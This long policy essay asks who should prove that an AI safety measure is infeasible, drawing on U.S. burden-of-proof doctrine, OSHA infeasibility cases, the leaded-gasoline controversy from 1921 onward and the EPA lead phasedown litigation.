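# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI developers claim safety measures are infeasible

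## Burdens of proof and kinds of infeasibility

A burden of proof is a rule about who must establish a disputed fact and who loses if nobody does. In AI regulation, the disputed fact can be whether a safety measure is possible. Legislators and regulators consider requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test, restrict or guard a model. A company may answer that the measure is impossible, will not be ready in time, costs too much, or would let competitors take the market. Each of these answers is an infeasibility claim. Such a claim may be true or false, and a company can sincerely believe a false one.

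Suppose a regulator proposes that no frontier model may be sold until its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts by expert testers to get instructions for making a dangerous virus. A developer says this cannot be done. It says its engineers have tried, and that the filters that come close also reject a large share of ordinary questions from doctors and biology students. The regulator cannot readily check this because the test results, the logs of what each filter blocked, the running costs and the engineers' notes are all on the developer's servers. Outside researchers can only query the finished product, and their few published results conflict, so the regulator must decide with little independent evidence.

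Unequal access to information is the realistic part of the story. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to have much less information and technical competence than the companies. They add that a company that fears lawsuits may avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks, because plaintiffs could later use the record against it. The same fear could plausibly discourage research on precautions, since a company may not want a record showing that a cheap safeguard works if it never installed it. So some of the evidence the regulator wants may not exist.

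None of this implies that the developer is lying. Bommasani and colleagues cite the history of oil and tobacco companies misrepresenting critical data, but they say expressly that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Whatever the developer's motives, a regulator who cannot see the data cannot tell an honest claim from a false one.

### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

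Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) traces this ambiguity back through the nineteenth century and distinguishes the two. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence presented is evenly balanced.

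The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. A law could require the developer to hand over its filter tests and still require the regulator to convince a judge that the filter is feasible. A regulator who cannot otherwise see the data may benefit more from getting the tests than from winning when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a close case. A Maryland couple argued that their school district's plan for their son Brian, who had learning disabilities, was inadequate. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the administrative law judge reconsidered the same plan, found the evidence in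 "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. Moving the burden would not have changed the result if the evidence had clearly favored one side. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

The Court remarked in passing that very few cases are so evenly balanced that the burden of proof decides them. But it was describing a setting in which parents could review all the school's records on their child and, if they disagreed with the school's evaluation, get an independent one at public expense. A regulator without comparable access to a developer's files should expect to end up undecided more often, and the burden would then decide more cases.

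The third term is the standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three levels. Ordinary civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. Courts use a stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, where more than money is at stake, such as before a state confines someone to a mental hospital. Criminal trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under a preponderance standard, the parties share the risk of a mistake about equally, and a stricter standard shifts more of that risk to the party with the burden of proof.

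The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is stricter. Let *p* be the probability the official assigns to the measure being feasible after hearing everything, and let *t* be the confidence the standard demands. If the regulator has the burden, the measure is required only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the developer has the burden, it is exempt only when 1 − *p* is greater than *t*, so the measure is required whenever *p* is at least 1 − *t*. With *t* at 0.5, the two rules disagree only in an exact tie. Courts do not generally put a number on clear and convincing evidence, but suppose it means 0.75. The rules then disagree for every value of *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, which is half the range and covers most of the doubtful cases.

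A standard of proof can also be so strict that nobody could meet it. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt partly for this reason. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet that standard, and that states might have to release people who badly needed treatment. A developer would face a similar problem if it had to prove beyond doubt that no adequate filter can exist, as would a regulator that had to prove beyond doubt that an untried filter will work.

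In American civil law, one side's control of the evidence apparently has little effect on the standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an employer had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The staff argued for a standard of clear and convincing evidence, partly because the employer controlled much of the relevant evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused and kept to preponderance of the evidence. Outside a few rare kinds of case, that is the default when neither a statute nor the Constitution requires more.

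### Proving danger and proving feasibility

People who argue about the burden of proof in safety regulation often mean different things by it. It can be the burden of proving that a product is dangerous, or the burden of proving that a precaution can or cannot be taken. The Kehoe rule, the lead industry's position that a product stays on sale until others prove it harmful, covers only the first.

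A construction case shows that the two questions can have different answers. In May 2006 the contractor Harry C. Crooker & Sons was replacing drains and pipes along a street in Brunswick, Maine. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, saw a backhoe operating about six or seven feet from a live power line, where the rule required ten. OSHA fined the company $2,800. Crooker answered that keeping ten feet away was infeasible on a street full of low wires.

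In *Harry C. Crooker & Sons v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (2008), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that OSHA did not have to prove that the wire endangered anyone on that street, because a rule forbidding work so close to live lines already presumes the hazard. But Crooker did have to prove infeasibility. It had to show that compliance was impossible or would make the work itself impossible, and also that it had protected its workers in some other way or that no other way existed. It showed neither. The power company could have switched the lines off, given proper notice, and its employee also mentioned covering or relocating them. Crooker had not contacted the company before starting work.

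Likewise, in the invented AI case, the regulator might have to prove that the model gives a novice real help in making a virus, while the developer has to prove that the 99 percent filter is infeasible. Either could succeed without the other. If both succeed, the model is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe enough. The regulator must then choose between tolerating the danger and keeping the model off the market, and the proof of infeasibility doesn't settle which. The second thing Crooker had to prove suggests a middle course of asking what else the firm did.

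A firm that fails to prove a safety measure infeasible may still be right that it is. In *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to OSHA citations, ruled against an employer that had not shown that safety nets and catch platforms were infeasible. The commission took no view on whether they were in fact feasible in building construction. If a regulator defeats an AI developer on the same ground, the requirement is in force, but the regulator still does not know whether anyone can meet it.

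### What a developer may mean by "it cannot be done"

Infeasibility claims come in at least five kinds, and the evidence that would settle each one is different.

| Kind of claim | What the developer asserts | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No known method achieves the required result | Well-documented failures by capable teams with full access to the model | One working example on a comparable model |
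| Timing | A method exists or is close, but not by the deadline | An engineering schedule whose slowest steps extra staff and computing power cannot shorten | A similar firm that did the same work faster |
| Economic | The cost is more than the firm or the industry can bear | Audited costs set against revenue | Firms that pay the cost and stay in business, or customers who would absorb it |
| Competitive | The firm could comply but would lose to rivals who do not | Customers who left after a firm adopted the measure alone | A rule that binds the rivals too, or firms that adopted it and kept their customers |
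| More harm than good | The measure would create a greater danger than it removes | Measurements of both dangers, with and without the measure | The same measurements pointing the other way, or a variant without the side effect |

A developer can use the same sentence to claim different kinds of infeasibility. In the invented case, the developer says that filters near 99 percent turn away doctors and students. It may mean that the filter would make the product unsellable (an economic claim), that customers would move to a rival without one (a competitive claim), or that the lost medical help outweighs the protection. The claim is not technical as the proposal stands, because a filter that refused every question would score 100 percent. It would become technical if the regulator also capped the share of legitimate questions a model may refuse. It is worth making the developer specify which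 claim it means before anyone argues about burdens of proof, because sales figures are not evidence of what a filter can do.

A single success refutes a claim that a measure is technically infeasible, while no number of failures quite proves it. Even an honest developer can only show that capable people tried hard, which is a reason to ask for evidence of serious effort rather than proof of impossibility. However, a success on a small research model may not carry over to a much larger one, which is why the table uses the word "comparable". The fact that nobody in the industry uses a measure yet should count for little. Crooker pointed out that no earlier pipe-laying job had involved switching off such lines, and the First Circuit replied that this might reflect lax enforcement or better-placed wires elsewhere.

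In the same opinion, the court accepted that cost matters and that it may be infeasible to make a company buy protection far out of proportion to the hazard. But a standard can be financially burdensome and still economically feasible, and Crooker had offered no evidence that it could not pass the extra cost on to the town. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is how much of a safeguard's cost its customers would bear. A rule also has to specify whether it measures economic feasibility for the individual developer or for the industry, because a cost that would put one small developer out of business may be trivial for the industry.

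The claim that a safety measure would do more harm than good sounds the most public-spirited. American workplace law recognizes a strict version of it, the "greater hazard" defense. According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 70 Greater Hazard* (2008), an employer must prove that complying would create greater hazards than not complying, not just new ones. It must also prove that it used other protective measures or had none available, and that applying for a variance (official permission to depart from the rule) would be inappropriate. Under that standard, a developer who says that a filter endangers patients would need figures for both the harm to patients with the filter and the risk from the virus without it, and would have to explain what it did instead.

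### Three ways to assign the burden

The regulator may have to prove feasibility. It could then impose the 99 percent requirement only if it showed that a method exists, or will exist by the deadline, at a cost developers can bear.

Alternatively, the developer may have to prove infeasibility. The requirement then applies unless the developer convinces the official that it cannot comply. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer must comply or keep the model off the market.

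The remaining possibility is to split the burden and let part of it shift. The regulator might first offer some evidence that the filter is achievable, such as a published result on a smaller model. The developer would then have to produce its own tests, and the official would weigh all the evidence. Massachusetts judges described this pattern in 1833, in a case that the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Greenwich Collieries*. Once the party with the burden has made an initial showing, the other side must produce evidence, but the burden of proving the fact stays with the first party. A statute that says "the burden shifts" therefore has to specify which burden shifts and who loses if the official is still undecided at the end.

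Under the default rules of American law, who bears the burden of proof can depend on when a developer objects. In formal hearings before federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of persuasion on "the proponent of a rule or order". Whoever claims an exemption usually bears the burden of proving it, a principle the First Circuit applied when Crooker argued that its power lines were insulated. A developer may therefore have nothing to prove if it objects to a requirement before it exists, but may have to prove the whole objection if it makes it a year later as a plea for an exemption. Legislatures can change either default. The Act's rule applies unless another statute provides otherwise, and van der Merwe and colleagues list burdens of proof among the rules that lawmakers could rewrite for lawsuits against AI developers.

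## Leaded gasoline from 1921 to 1966: the claim that nothing else would work

In 1925, the makers of leaded gasoline told American officials that nothing else would stop engine knock, the hammering sound of fuel burning too fast inside a cylinder. No law specified who had to prove this claim. An engine gets more work from each gallon if it compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark, but ordinary gasoline at the time knocked under high compression. A cure for knock would let carmakers build more powerful and more economical engines.

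Charles Kettering, who headed research at General Motors (GM), and Thomas Midgley, who ran his fuel work, pursued two ways to stop engine knock (Kovarik, 1994, *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*). One was to replace 10 to 50 percent of the gasoline with a liquid that resists knock, such as alcohol or benzene (then usually called benzol). The other was to add a tiny amount of a potent compound. On December 9, 1921, their laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead, a lead compound that dissolves in gasoline, and found that two or three grams per gallon was enough to quiet the engine. Treating a gallon cost about a penny, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005).

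GM began selling the fuel in February 1923 without having done safety research. Several scientists had warned Midgley about the compound, and in late 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked about the danger to the public. Midgley, who spent that winter recovering from lead poisoning, replied that the question had received serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken."

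### The deaths and the bans

Workers who made the concentrated fluid began dying in September 1923. Two died at GM's operation in Dayton and, by Kovarik's count, eight at the chemical company DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. The worst episode came in October 1924 at Standard Oil's new unit in Bayway, New Jersey. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that of the 49 men there, five died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. These figures total 15 deaths, but DuPont's 1936 legal history gave 17, and other counts differ.

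New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned leaded gasoline, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. In early May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive, suspended sales. By then the public associated the product with madness, and a federal conference on its safety was two weeks away.

### "The only material available"

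Midgley had already set out the defense in April, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. He said that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could produce these results, and that the public's continued economical use of cars depended on them. He also said that abandoning it could not be justified unless its manufacture posed a "grave and inescapable hazard." The first statement is an infeasibility claim. The second sets a burden of proof with a demanding standard, and it covers only hazards from manufacturing, not from exhaust.

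More than 100 people attended the Public Health Service's conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. Kovarik describes the lack of alternatives as Ethyl's main defense there, but the stenographic record, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), suggests that the defense was somewhat evasive and that Kettering, who spoke first, did not say that only lead stopped knock. He said that his laboratory had got high compression without knock from alcohols and from the benzene family, but not "in the great volume of fuel of the paraffin series", meaning ordinary American gasoline. Minutes later he mentioned that the laboratory's standard of comparison was ordinary gasoline with 40 percent benzol mixed in, which did allow higher compression. His real objection must therefore have been to supply or cost rather than chemistry. Kovarik notes that nobody asked Kettering why the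 industry could not blend other compounds into its gasoline.

Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for the companies, argued mostly from conservation. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that cost very little and might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further. Giving it up merely out of fear, he said, would be an "unheard-of blunder". Commander E. E. Wilson of the Navy made the most direct claim of necessity that day, and he had test evidence for it, though from only two other fuels. He said that leaded aviation gasoline was "the only satisfactory fuel" the Navy had, because the two special fuels it had tried smelled so bad, and seemed so toxic, that it had withdrawn them.

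The physicians present did not believe that lead was the only answer, but they could not name another. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, reported that his chemist colleagues thought lead was by no means the only possible additive. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said she was "utterly unwilling to believe" that nothing else would work. During the First World War, she noted, British factories coated fighter planes with a varnish containing a poisonous solvent, tetrachlorethane, which made about 92 workers ill and killed 12. Members of Parliament asked about every death, the ministry put its chemists to work, and in 1917, with Britain desperate for planes, it announced a substitute. Hamilton argued that chemists find a replacement when somebody makes them look for one. This was a good argument, but it could not establish that a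 replacement for lead existed in May 1925. According to a GM researcher's memoir that Kovarik quotes, Hamilton told Kettering during a break that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline, and he offered her twice her salary to name one.

The *New York World* reported that the original plan for the conference had included presentations by inventors who said they had additives as good as lead and less dangerous. At the last minute the conference decided that alternatives were outside its scope, and a meeting that some had expected to last four or five days ended after one. There may have been innocent reasons for this. Cumming had called the meeting to establish the health hazard, and Henderson himself asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense. But the companies could keep relying on lead's importance in their arguments, because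 the one forum able to examine alternatives had declined to consider them.

### What the companies knew

Some of the evidence against Midgley's claim was in his own published work. In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car, fueled by gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol, from Dayton to a meeting of automotive engineers in Indianapolis. He told them that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In June 1922, six months after the discovery of the lead additive, he and his colleague T. A. Boyd told the same society that benzene's ability to reduce knock "has been known for some time". They expected the use of benzene, and particularly alcohol, to grow as petroleum supplies declined. Midgley had also applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and gasoline.

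The private record, as Kovarik reconstructs it, also suggests that people in the industry took alternatives seriously. Midgley confidentially advised Navy fliers planning a Pacific crossing to use a mixture of gasoline, benzol and alcohol rather than risk leaded gasoline, which still fouled spark plugs and valves. In 1924 Irénée du Pont, of the DuPont company, wrote to GM's president that the lead additive might "be killed by a better substitute". That November, five months before Midgley told the chemists that nothing but lead would work, a German chemical company showed Kettering another additive, iron carbonyl. In a draft telegram, Kettering described it as non-poisonous and estimated that matching a pound of the lead compound, which then cost between $1.16 and $1.66, would cost 70 cents.

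Shortly after the conference, Howard sent Kettering a memo listing three types of substitute already on the market. He thought two of them were inferior, but benzol blends were "equal or superior" to Standard's leaded gasoline in resisting knock. Standard's benzol blend sold so well around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with the leaded product.

These memos are known mainly through Kovarik, who worked from files of Midgley's that became public in 1991. The laboratory notebooks and the minutes of Ethyl's board are missing, and *ETHYL: The 1920s conflict over leaded gasoline & alternative fuels* reports that in 2002 the industry had tens of thousands of documents from a lawsuit sealed. A fuller archive might show that the companies tested the alternatives in good faith and rejected them, but it is very unlikely to show that the companies didn't know about the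 alternatives, given what Midgley had published.

### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe stated the companies' position on proof in the form that lasted. GM had hired Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati, in 1924 to study the poisonings in Dayton. He told the conference that the companies would immediately stop distributing leaded gasoline if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, but that a material so important for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls this position a paradigm, and Alan Loeb, whose work Nriagu draws on, calls it the Kehoe rule.

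The rule put the burden of persuasion on the critics but set no standard of proof. It also left Ethyl to decide whether the critics had met that burden, because Cumming had said at the start of the conference that no federal law let his agency act even against a proven danger. Loeb points out that Ethyl did well under either outcome. If lead was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if lead was harmful, proving it would take years, while the public bore the risk.

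Kehoe required facts because of the product's importance, which rested partly on the belief that nothing else could replace it. Modest evidence of danger might justify a ban when a cheap substitute exists, because a mistaken ban would do little harm. Without a substitute, a mistaken ban would be a disaster, so people want to be very sure of the danger first. The untested claim that nothing else would work seems to have raised the standard of proof on danger in this way. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most public health professionals, faced with the argument that fuel was scarce, wanted overwhelming evidence of harm before a ban.

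Some attendees wanted the opposite rule. M. DeM. Touart, whose hospital had treated survivors of Bayway, said officials should keep the fuel off the market until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". That standard is also flawed, because hardly any chemical could meet it. The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts. It endorsed Ethyl's temporary suspension of sales "as wise", after Howard objected "most strenuously" to any resolution calling for a halt.

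### Who could produce the proof

A rule that requires facts favors whoever controls the research. In September 1923 GM agreed to pay the U.S. Bureau of Mines to study exhaust from leaded gasoline, on condition that the Bureau issue no progress reports to the press. Bureau officials also avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case of leaks. A clause added to the contract in June 1924 required the Bureau to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked to add "approval", and the Bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over a government study of its product.

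The Bureau published preliminary findings the day after the last Bayway victim died. It judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the experimenters had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust collect as it would on a street.

Kehoe's own evidence at the conference was weaker still. He had painted guinea pigs with leaded gasoline and compared them with untreated ones, but both groups contained about the same amount of lead. Dust from returned cans of the additive, stored in the same room, had probably contaminated them all. Kehoe called the experiment spoiled. Henderson thought the accident fairly illustrated what happens when people leave lead lying around. Under the Kehoe rule, however, a failed experiment counts in the product's favor because it does not prove a hazard.

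Kehoe went on to dominate the field. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Nriagu quotes him describing the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject". The people who had to prove harm therefore depended on an institution that their opponents paid for, although this doesn't show that his measurements were dishonest.

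### The 1926 committee

The Surgeon General's committee had about seven months, and it examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati: drivers, garage workers and filling-station attendants, some exposed to leaded gasoline and some not, and a comparison group from plants with heavy lead dust. Some of the exposed men had changes in their red blood cells, but none had clear lead poisoning. To assess exposure in the streets, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory that implied 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik argues that this could have been true only of new engines.

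*Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds" at present for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee did not claim to have shown that the fuel was safe. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Surgeon General Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue it.

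A second research recommendation, to look for alternatives, also failed. C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, a committee member, proposed an intensive search for additives containing less poisonous metals or no metal. Ford had written to him about German synthetic alcohol as a promising cure for knock. According to Kovarik, Winslow's proposal was left out of the final report, which recommended only a study of "related problems connected with the use of motor fuels". So the government funded neither a continuing search for harm nor a search for a substitute. Kehoe took over the health studies at the industry's expense and reported in 1928 that he had found no evidence of a hazard.

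Thirty years later, officials still had little other evidence. In January 1959, a committee advising the US Public Health Service met to consider raising the maximum dose of the additive from three to four cubic centimeters per gallon. To prepare, the committee read the 1925 conference proceedings, the 1926 report, and other scientific publications.

### From "impossible" to "expensive"

By 1965 the claim had changed. At a federal symposium that December, Ethyl Corporation presented *Evaluation of Use vs. Non-Use of TEL in Gasoline* (1965), a study of what would happen if refiners had to do without lead. The study begins by calling lead additives an "essential ingredient", then explains that refiners use them for economic reasons. It also describes, process by process, how the industry could make unleaded gasoline with about the same octane rating, the standard measure of resistance to knock.

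Ethyl's engineers simulated the whole U.S. refining industry on a computer and compared the cheapest way of meeting demand with and without lead. They estimated that without lead, refiners would have to invest $3 billion in new equipment, about a third of the value of their existing processing plant. Gasoline would cost about 30 percent more to make, or roughly 2.6 cents more a gallon. Crude oil consumption would rise by more than 10 percent, but total raw material use would rise by only about 5 percent because refiners would stop using liquids from natural gas. At least 100 small refineries, about a third of the total, would probably have to close.

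A regulator or other outsider could check this claim, as nobody could have checked Midgley's, because it was an economic claim with figures and the study published its assumptions. The study assumed an annual charge of 36 percent of the new investment, to cover maintenance, taxes, depreciation, interest and profit, and it assumed that unleaded fuel must match the octane ratings of the day. The company also considered adapting cars to lower-octane fuel, and said that this would raise gasoline consumption by about 10 percent and cost drivers $2 billion a year. The study compares refining with and without lead but does not model a gradual withdrawal, which is how the government later removed lead. It also puts no value on any harm to health.

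The health side of the argument changed in the same year. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had been measuring traces of lead to date the earth, and kept finding his samples contaminated by lead from everyday surroundings. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. This challenged the basis of Kehoe's work. Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that men with no known exposure excreted as much lead as exposed men, and he later built a theory on the idea that some lead in the body is natural and harmless. Patterson argued that earlier researchers had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it.

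Patterson and Kehoe both testified in the summer of 1966 before a Senate committee under Edmund Muskie. Patterson attacked the health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. When senators asked Kehoe about alternatives to leaded gasoline, he replied, according to Kovarik, that his research had shown leaded gasoline was not a public health problem, so there was no need to consider alternatives, if any existed. His reply shows that under the Kehoe rule, industry does not have to defend the claim that nothing else will work until critics prove harm. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job because of his position.

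### Was the claim false?

A 1986 toxicology textbook stated that nobody had found a cost-effective alternative to lead for preventing engine knock. Rosner and Markowitz, severe critics of the companies, wrote in 1989 that the additive had made possible the automobile "essentially as we know it today". Kovarik says there was "no truth" to the claim that no alternatives existed. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a substitute can work in an engine and still be too scarce or expensive for every car.

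Midgley's statement was false as a technical claim, and he knew enough to recognize that. Alcohol and benzene stopped engine knock. A Commerce Department report published the week before the conference noted that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends.

On supply, the companies had a better case than Kovarik's verdict suggests, judging by his own figures. Boyd calculated in 1921 that all the coal mined in the country in a year could yield about 900 million gallons of benzene. At 40 percent of the blend, that would have treated at most about 2.25 billion gallons of fuel, or a little under a fifth of the 12 billion gallons that Kettering expected Americans to burn in 1925. No real industry would have reached that limit, but Midgley's sales target in 1923 had been 20 percent of the market. Benzene might conceivably have supplied much of the market that Ethyl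 was aiming for. It could not have supplied anywhere near the nearly 90 percent that Ethyl held by the late 1930s, and it was also hazardous.

Alcohol production had more room to grow, but it was also further from meeting the need. Blending 10 to 20 percent alcohol into all gasoline would have required 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons a year, at least 12 times what American distillers made for industry in 1921. When Kettering and Boyd said, as they often did, that alcohol would consume about half the country's farmland or food crops, they were assuming it would replace gasoline altogether. By the same arithmetic, a 20 percent blend would have taken less than a tenth of the crops. Prohibition was a real obstacle, and GM's own laboratory had trouble obtaining alcohol for experiments.

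The cost of alcohol is harder to establish. In 1921 Midgley put alcohol from farm waste at $2 a gallon, which was far too expensive. Ford's letter to Winslow gave a price of 10 to 20 cents a gallon for German synthetic alcohol. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 20 percent blend would have cost 2 to 4 cents, partly offset by savings on the gasoline it replaced. The lead in a gallon cost about a penny, and drivers paid an extra three cents a gallon for leaded gasoline. But the German plant made only 60,000 gallons of alcohol a month, and nobody knew what the price would be at a thousand times that volume.

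Iron carbonyl looked cheaper than lead, but Kettering found that it coated the spark plugs and suspected that it wore out engines. Its German makers denied the wear and sold it in Europe from 1926. Lead had fouled spark plugs too, and GM's researchers had kept working until they fixed the problem by adding a bromine compound. It is difficult to say how hard they tried with iron. Better refining may have been the strongest alternative. Boyd and Howard agreed in 1960 that it had done more than lead to improve gasoline, and Kovarik credits it with raising octane by 20 to 30 points, compared with about 9 for a normal dose of lead. But much of that improvement came after 1925, so it could not have replaced lead that year.

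A more defensible claim would have been that no other single additive was as cheap and plentiful as lead. That was probably true in 1925, if one ignores lead's harm to people. But it would not have shown that the country needed lead in nearly all its gasoline, since several partial substitutes together might have met much of the demand. The textbook's phrase "cost-effective" also leaves out the harm to people, which lead's price never included.

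### What one remembered case can show

People remember leaded gasoline because it ended badly. If the additive had proved harmless, few historians would have gone through Midgley's files, and his exaggeration in April 1925 would be little known. Nriagu says that the tobacco, asbestos and mercury industries used versions of the same defense, but those cases are also famous because they ended badly, so they do not show how often companies are wrong when they claim a safety measure is infeasible. Estimating that would require a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes, including companies whose claims turned out to be right.

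The case shows that a distinguished engineer can publicly deny that there are alternatives when he has driven on them, published on them and tried to patent them. Such a denial can mislead even hostile experts for sixty years. Hamilton and Henderson distrusted the claim from the start, but that helped them little without someone who knew fuel chemistry and had the authority to question Kettering.

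Officials could have checked the claim that nothing else would work without seeing secret memos. The Midgley and Boyd paper had been out for three years, and Standard's benzol blend was sold at the pump in Baltimore. Officials judging a frontier AI developer's claim that a safety measure is infeasible may have no such paper to consult.

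## Removing lead from gasoline: what regulators had to prove and what it cost

In 1970, four years after Kehoe told senators that there was no need to consider alternatives to leaded gasoline, Congress gave the federal government the power to restrict it. Section 211 of the Clean Air Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "control or prohibit" a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The government still had to make the case against lead, but Ethyl no longer decided whether the evidence was sufficient. The law left unclear whether EPA could act on a risk or had to show that leaded gasoline had already harmed people.

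### Alternatives and substitutes under section 211

Before restricting an additive on health grounds, EPA had to consider the medical and scientific evidence and whether there were other "technologically or economically feasible means" of meeting the emission standards for cars. According to *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit decision that settled what "will endanger" meant, the House bill would have let EPA act only after a specific finding that no other feasible means existed. EPA itself would then have had to prove that the alternatives were infeasible before it could restrict lead. Congress dropped that requirement and required EPA only to consider the alternatives.

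To prohibit an additive outright, EPA had to make and publish one formal finding, that the ban would not lead refiners to use another additive that endangered health as much or more. It did not need this finding to cut lead to a low level without banning it. These provisions did not require EPA to prove that refiners could manage without lead, although EPA did collect evidence on this and judges later reviewed it.

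A separate clause let EPA restrict additives that damage emission controls. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so EPA required most filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974. Carmakers were adopting the converters to meet emission standards that they had said in a 1973 court case they could not meet in time. The unleaded requirement probably did more to remove lead than the health limits did. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) attributes about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries, and the rest to drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel.

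### The demand for proof of actual harm

EPA first proposed limits on lead in gasoline to protect health in February 1972. After reading the comments, it concluded that it was virtually impossible to say exactly how much airborne lead was dangerous, because people also take in lead from food, and some children eat old paint. It argued instead that gasoline added significantly to a total that was already too high for many people. In October 1973 the D.C. Circuit, ruling on a motion by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave the agency 30 days to decide. The rule EPA issued in November cut the average lead content of all gasoline in steps, to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979.

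Ethyl, DuPont, two other chemical companies and a refiners' trade association challenged the rule. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the harm had to come from gasoline lead "in and of itself". In December 1974 a panel of judges set the rule aside by two votes to one.

Judge Wilkey's opinion for the panel, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), in the Environmental Law Reporter, did not go quite as far as the companies' argument. He thought it would be "preposterous" to ignore the other lead in people's bodies. But he held that EPA had to show that gasoline added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount alone caused a significant health hazard. He said that risks could be assessed only from facts. He saw no real difference between proving past harm and predicting future harm, because he thought the only convincing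 evidence that something will hurt people is that it already has.

Wilkey's argument has some force. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for fifty years, so if it was harmful there should have been victims to count. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, later explained why they were hard to count. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, and the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people large doses to get results sooner.

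The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in March 1976 by five votes to four. Wright now wrote for the majority, and Wilkey dissented. In June, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

The majority held that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and leave it untouched. Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be probable. The majority rejected any fixed probability and said that a smaller risk of a greater harm could also count as danger. The test is roughly whether the probability of harm multiplied by its size is large enough, though the court put no numbers on it. For lead poisoning, the majority found a "significant risk" sufficient.

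The court also rejected the demand that EPA consider lead from gasoline in isolation. Suppose a person has 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from the air. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but together they are a definite threat to health. If EPA had to judge each source separately, it could rarely regulate any of them.

The companies attacked EPA's studies one at a time. The majority replied that no single study had to be decisive, and that EPA could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". This reasoning is sound if the studies err independently. Suppose each result is twice as likely if gasoline adds significant lead to people's blood as if it doesn't. Five independent results would multiply the odds by 32, but five results that share a flaw may be little stronger as evidence than one. The population studies shared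 a flaw because none had measured how much lead people ate. EPA dealt with this by comparing people within the same city or neighborhood, where diets were probably similar, and by using two laboratory experiments that took diet into account. Both found that a significant part of the lead in the subjects' blood came from the air, in amounts close to what EPA had calculated.

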